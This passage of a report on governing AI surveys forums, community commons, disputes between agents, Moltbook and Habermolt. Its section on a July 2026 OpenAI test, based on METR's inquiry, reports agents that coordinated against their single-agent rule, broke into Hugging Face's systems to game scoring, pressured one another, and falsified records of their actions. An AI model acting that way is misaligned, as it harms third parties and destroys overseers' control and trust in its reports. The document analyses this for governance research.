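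They found that a central body can be powerful. The World Trade Organization is so influential that negotiators of some environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies may work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons from 1987, although these are potent greenhouse gases, and its members took decades to correct this. A central body also makes it easier for poor countries and civil society groups to take part, because they cannot send experts to every meeting.

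However, large agreements are slow to reach. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 per cent. A central body is also vulnerable, because lobbyists can concentrate on one target and a single failure affects everything it does. Finally, it may have to choose between strict rules that keep important countries out and weak rules that everyone accepts, which Cihon and colleagues call the dilemma of breadth and depth.

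Cihon and colleagues thought that choosing between forums could help or harm. Activists obtained a ban on landmines by moving to a new forum, but rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property to bodies that suited them. The researchers concluded that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They proposed monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps on their own initiative.

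Later events give the clearest evidence of the dilemma of breadth and depth. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory testing before deployment and work towards an international institution, but the US and China did not sign. The White House accord has the opposite problem: it includes several leading developers but has no legal force.

The argument about slowness has also held up, but it doesn't apply only to global bodies. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The EU already had a parliament and a court, so a world body starting from nothing would probably take longer. The number of forums has also grown. Singapore has proposed a UN convention and Canada a Technology Stability Board, and the EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Uuk cites a Financial Times report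 that the EU hopes for more success now that Trump's party has lost both chambers of Congress in November.

The evidence on participation is more favourable to central bodies. In June, 29 of the 42 national delegations at a plenary of the ITU's security group came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. An established forum can evidently attract poorer countries, although their attendance does not show how much they influenced the standards.

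Supporters of many centres also expect them to be resilient. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that a decentralised system has redundancy and can work around a failure at any single point. Cihon and colleagues similarly observed that all the parts of such a system would have to fail at once for the whole to fail. Simultaneous failure is more likely than it sounds, because the Commission, the states and the evaluators all depend heavily on what the same few developers know and disclose. If a company does not notice what its agents have done, all the bodies that rely on its reports will miss it too.

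Independent verification would reduce this shared weakness, and it is the function that would benefit most from a central body. Singapore's foreign minister has pointed to the ITU as a model for standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification, and treats the two as separate jobs. Similarly, American police services were found to work well with many patrol forces and few crime laboratories. If developers gave it access, a shared laboratory could test models for many countries, and each country could still decide which models to allow.

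### Community projects and the company that hosts them

Communities, as well as governments and large companies, can be centres of governance. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) classifies projects in which communities look after the resources that AI depends on. It sorts them by the resource held in common (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, or energy) and by the task of governance, taken from Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles. This gives 40 combinations, and one project can cover several.

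In a data trust, for example, a trustee manages pooled data and has a duty to the people the data describes. A data cooperative belongs to its members, like a credit union. BigScience, a large research collaboration, produced an openly licensed language model on a supercomputer that public bodies made available. Garrido-Merchán also includes public computing programmes in the US and Europe, but these are less like Ostrom's cases because governments fund them and can change their terms.

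A model or a dataset can be called a commons because the work and equipment needed to keep it useful are scarce, even though copying it leaves the original intact. This upkeep includes storage, documentation and defending the licence, and users can benefit from it without contributing. Garrido-Merchán lists such free-riding among the main dangers, along with companies that exaggerate how open their models are and dependence on scarce computing power.

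These projects have limited authority. A cooperative can refuse to supply its data, and a community can choose the licence for its model. Neither can inspect or delay a model that a company trained without them. They constrain other centres mainly by offering an alternative, which makes it easier to leave a commercial supplier.

That alternative often depends on Hugging Face, whose platform hosts many open models and datasets and which helped organise BigScience. In September, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). The projects keep their licences and can still make their own decisions. But the platform's owner can change the terms for finding and downloading their work, and a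 single company would supply both the chips and the main platform where open projects share their work.

Nvidia's promise rests only on its reputation. Communities would be safer with a contractual right to export everything they have stored, and with working copies elsewhere. Even with those protections, leaving would be a burden, because the files are simple to copy but the discussions, links and habits that bring users to them are harder to move.

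### Disputes between agents of different platforms

None of these bodies was set up to settle disputes between agents that work for different people on different platforms. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and nobody will be able to settle disputes across platforms. Existing rules do little to prevent this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* likewise finds that current frameworks are not equipped to handle the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

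Suppose a traveller's agent on one platform books a room from a hotel's agent on another, and the two platforms' records show different prices. Each platform can suspend its own agent, but neither can make the other accept its records. The traveller could sue the hotel in an ordinary court, but a cross-border lawsuit over €40 is not worth the trouble. Banks handle similar cases through the card networks, whose rules decide which bank bears the loss when a customer disputes a payment. Agent platforms could agree on a similar procedure, and the ITU's work on auditable records could supply the evidence for it.

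A second kind of harm is harder to bring before any court. Baronchelli points out that people authorise their agents' individual bargains, but nobody authorises the prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of them. In simulated markets, pricing programs have learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating with each other. A customer who overpays in such a market may have no broken contract or agreement between sellers to point to, so a tribunal that heard only disputes between two named parties would not help. Baronchelli rejects a single sovereign and prefers to divide powers among several institutions, as financial markets do. At least one of them would have to be able to examine the combined behaviour of agents on all the platforms and order changes, and the platforms would have to give it their records.

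## Observation: AI agents in shared systems and public roles

Investigators can examine agents' combined behaviour only if they have records of it, and such records exist for a few cases. In one, agents organised themselves although nobody had planned it. In others, people gave agents a forum, a mandate or a title. These descriptions do not reliably show who made the rules, who could object or who was accountable for the result.

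### An unplanned organisation inside a test

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research conducted the inquiry.

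Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they shared an interest in getting the scoring program to accept a false solution, and they divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to that agent.

The agents also developed conventions that let one agent "own" a shared resource, tell others to hold off, or veto an action. In one case, a stored program disappeared. Only its owner was supposed to replace it, but the owner did not respond. A teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, and replaced the program when no veto arrived. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate, and took back control. In effect, the teammate had used a temporary emergency power after giving notice and allowing time for objections.

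Other agents followed this procedure only nominally. One allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes of a riskier proposal, received none and went ahead. Some ignored requests to hold off or overwrote each other's work. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, several began to sign messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. The investigators counted 429 signed messages, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

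Informal rules can therefore develop among agents within days and solve practical problems. Törnberg sees the incident as an example of informal practice departing from formal rules. OpenAI's rule that agents should work alone was still in force, but the agents no longer followed it.

The conventions helped agents manage shared projects but did not protect outsiders. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before the intrusion, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it, although agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assignment. At least one judged the intrusion malicious and stayed out. A majority vote would probably not have stopped it. Hugging Face had no vote or veto and could only cut off access.

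Agents also pressured each other. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks. One agent hesitated but apparently agreed after another told it that it had little to lose and could save hundreds.

OpenAI set the formal rules and operated the agents, so it was the obvious party to answer for the result. The agents' own records were not wholly reliable for holding anyone responsible. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though METR found only small tests of this kind. An institution would need records that its agents cannot change.

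METR's inquiry had limits too. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from the report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. They could not query the internal model that was most involved.

The incident also cannot show how agents behave inside a designed institution, because all these agents had the same operator, many had the same goal, and they had not agreed to obey any authority. Agents with rival principals might have used vetoes to obstruct one another or reported the intrusion. A useful experiment would give similar agents impossible tasks, offer only some of them an official way to report the problem, and compare how the two groups behave.

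Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that even well-behaved agents may not form a well-behaved population. In their analogy, 90 of 100 fishing boats turn back after a warning about whales, while the other ten carry on and return with the only catch. If nothing changes, fewer boats will turn back next time. In July the problem was almost the opposite, because the agents were too ready to help each other.

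### A forum for agents and the people behind it

Moltbook opened to AI agents in January 2026. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this activity people had prompted.

Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent scored below 0.5 and 54.8 per cent scored above 1.

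To check the method, Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing. This shows that their owners were paying attention, but not that people had prompted particular posts. The measure can also mistake human prompting for automation if someone prompts an agent every morning, or make the reverse error if a program uses random delays. Neither the content of the posts nor the characteristics of the owners' accounts matched the classification by timing.

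The percentages are therefore uncertain, but other evidence also suggests strong human influence. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites a finding that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that define an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Even an agent that posts without a prompt may be carrying out its owner's wishes. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

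Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the forum's comments in Li's data, until the platform intervened and reduced their share of activity to 0.5 per cent. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that attention was also concentrated, with the top tenth of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions.

Ties between agents were rarely mutual. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a reciprocity of 0.129, which means about 13 per cent of ties went both ways. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts the figure at about 1 per cent and treats it as a lower bound. Both estimates are low, and they probably differ because they rest on different data and definitions. Agents that seldom deal with each other again have little cooperation to withdraw. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether this pattern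 was a thin imitation of human exchange or a different form of social behaviour.

There are also signs that agents enforce norms informally. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) cites a study in which potentially risky posts drew more norm-enforcing replies than neutral posts did. A critical reply works as a mild penalty only if its target loses something, such as attention. Agents may also write such replies because of their training, regardless of the forum's norms.

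In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) followed the forum for longer, collecting 13.5 million posts and comments from late January to mid-June. They measured how much each author's texts from a given week differed from one another. Identical texts score 0, and unrelated posts by different users of the human forum Reddit score about 0.89. Among authors observed for eight weeks, Reddit users averaged 0.79 and agents 0.49. Agents' scores also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, so a forum with many active agents may offer fewer distinct views over time.

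Some owners resisted this narrowing. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners whose agents differed from others more than usual. Among those whose agents also produced varied output, 69 per cent said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39 per cent of the rest. The two groups did not differ clearly in how often they changed their agents' settings. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the effect of supervision depends on what the owner wants from the agent.

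Moltbook's operators set the rules of the forum, and owners set the rules for their agents. An owner who objected to an agent's conduct could rewrite its instructions. In principle the owner was also responsible for the agent's posts, but Li describes a security flaw that let people post as any agent, so an agent's name on a post was not enough to establish who was responsible.

### Agents that deliberate for people

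In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clearer mandate. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and can then join discussions without asking. At the time of the study, the platform had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

In each deliberation, an agent writes an opinion on its user's behalf. It may also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks all the proposed statements. The platform then applies the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats each of the others in a pairwise comparison. If the majorities form a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories.

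When someone adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking until the agents reconsider it. This lets the count continue while users are away, but the result can temporarily depend on preferences that neither the users nor their agents expressed.

Low and colleagues tested how well people's views entered the system by measuring how similar the opinions in a deliberation were. A higher figure means more similar opinions.

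| How the opinion was produced | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By the platform's agents, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By agents hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Models probably produce a standard opinion of their own when they have little information about what a user thinks. But people who agree to an interview may also have more unusual views, and only 33 opinions came from interviews.

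To test aggregation, Low and colleagues compared the winning statements from ten deliberations with statements produced by nine other methods. Two AI judges decided whether each statement represented the participating agents better than a simple summary did. The platform's statements beat the summary in 62 per cent of comparisons according to one judge and 93 per cent according to the other. But they were vague, scoring 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them.

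A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 for practicality. Low and colleagues conclude that statements become less representative as they become more practical, but their judges disagreed sharply on this point. The specific statements won 26 per cent of the comparisons on representativeness according to one judge and 87 per cent according to the other. The judges also worked from the agents' profiles and opinions, so the test does not show whether the users would have endorsed any of the statements.

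Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent contributes, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to misrepresent them. But only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the platform's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Correcting an agent's memory changes its future opinions but not its existing ones, so when a user finds a mistake, the user has more to correct if the agent has been very active.

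The researchers set Habermolt's rules, and each user can object to what their own agent says. Nobody has to act on the winning statement, so little accountability is needed yet. If a town council adopted such statements as policy, it would need evidence that users had approved their agents' opinions, because users who never read those opinions have not consented to them by staying silent.

### Titles without authority, and authority without titles

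In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as the minister responsible for public procurement. According to the Greek news site Reporter, he said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data, not final decisions. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* also notes that Diella would not have sole charge of procurement.

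More than a year later, Diella's visible role was still modest, and looked more like a spokesperson's than a minister's. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated announcement by the government's Media and Information Agency, described using AI in procurement as a goal for the following autumn. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister, a human, expected this to begin that autumn. In November, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

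The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud. The police could only arrest a person. El País reports that by February 2026, prosecutors had placed the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest, in an investigation that included alleged bid-rigging. These are only allegations, but people who control a system's data and instructions can take bribes even if the software cannot.

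An AI delegate in a blockchain organisation can have real authority without a title. These organisations, often called DAOs, hold money in smart contracts and let token holders vote on how to spend it. In a common design, token holders can lend their voting power to a delegate. The contract does not check whether a person or a program controls the delegate's account. If the delegate's votes decide a proposal, the contract can pay out the money without anyone's signature.

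Copying an AI delegate adds no votes, because the votes belong to the tokens. But if 40 delegates run on the same model, they may vote as a bloc that no token owner intended to create. Owners can usually take back their voting power before the next proposal, but this does not recover money already spent. The operator ought to answer for the delegate's votes, but may be anonymous. An organisation could therefore require AI delegates to name a responsible operator, and could delay large payments so that owners have time to object.

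### Replacing fixed rules with an agent

Nathan Schneider, who builds tools for online self-government, changed his mind partly because of the weaknesses of blockchain organisations. As he writes in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he had long argued against "implicit feudalism", in which whoever runs an online community's server also rules the community. His remedy was a fixed program that would hold the administrator's powers and carry out the procedures members chose, such as a vote to replace a moderator.

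This proved hard to build, and few communities adopted it. Participants in blockchain organisations with such rules often found ways to game them, and complicated rules can give more power to technical experts. Schneider now thinks an AI agent might do better. A community would write a constitution in ordinary language, and the agent would interpret it and use the administrator's powers accordingly. He was influenced by Anthropic's long constitution for its Claude models and by the ability of OpenClaw agents to manage technical systems. He says he reached this conclusion reluctantly, and he reports no trial.

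People without programming skills could write and understand such a constitution, but responsibility for bad decisions would be harder to trace. When a fixed program makes a bad decision, members can look for the rule or bug that produced it. The community is responsible for the text an agent follows, but the agent's interpretation also depends on a model that some company trained and may update.

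Schneider suggests a supermajority could override the agent. For this to work, the agent must not control the vote count or its own access. Otherwise, a two-thirds vote to remove it would take effect only if the agent cooperated. A separate fixed program could count the votes and cut off access, which would combine Schneider's old approach with his new one. The platform that hosts the community could still overrule both the program and the agent.

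### Swarms as group agents

Sometimes many agents cause harm together and nobody can trace it to one agent or person. The philosopher Christian List calls this a responsibility gap. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), he compares groups of AI agents to corporations and states, which he regards as agents in their own right. To count as an agent, a group must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue them. A well-organised company meets these conditions, unlike a crowd crossing a square.

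The agents in the July incident came closer than those on Moltbook to meeting these conditions. They shared information about their surroundings, pursued a common aim and acted together. It is less clear whether the group had goals of its own that would survive a change of members, since its activity declined sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running.

A group can also be more competent than its members. List describes a study of multiple-choice exams in which the most common answer in a class did much better on average than individual students. Suppose that 11 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. If the 11 were instead copies of a model with the same accuracy, and always gave the same answer, the majority would be right only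 60 per cent of the time. The July group instead gained its advantage by dividing work and sharing results, which even identical agents can do.

The law can hold a corporation liable even when no employee or director is individually at fault. List sees this as a possible template for AI. A corporation can be punished by taking its assets, but List asks how anyone would punish an AI system. The July group owned nothing, so making it a legal person would have given Hugging Face a defendant that could not pay, and might have helped OpenAI shift the blame. OpenAI is a corporation, so corporate liability could in principle cover the harm without giving its agents a new legal status.

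That solution is harder to apply when the agents have many owners, as on Moltbook or in a market where prices rise through thousands of separate bargains. Owners could pay into a common fund before their agents join, to compensate people for harm that nobody can trace to one agent. Contributions might depend on how active each agent is. But careful owners would be paying for harm caused by careless ones, so the fund would still need to recover money from any owner whose responsibility it could prove.
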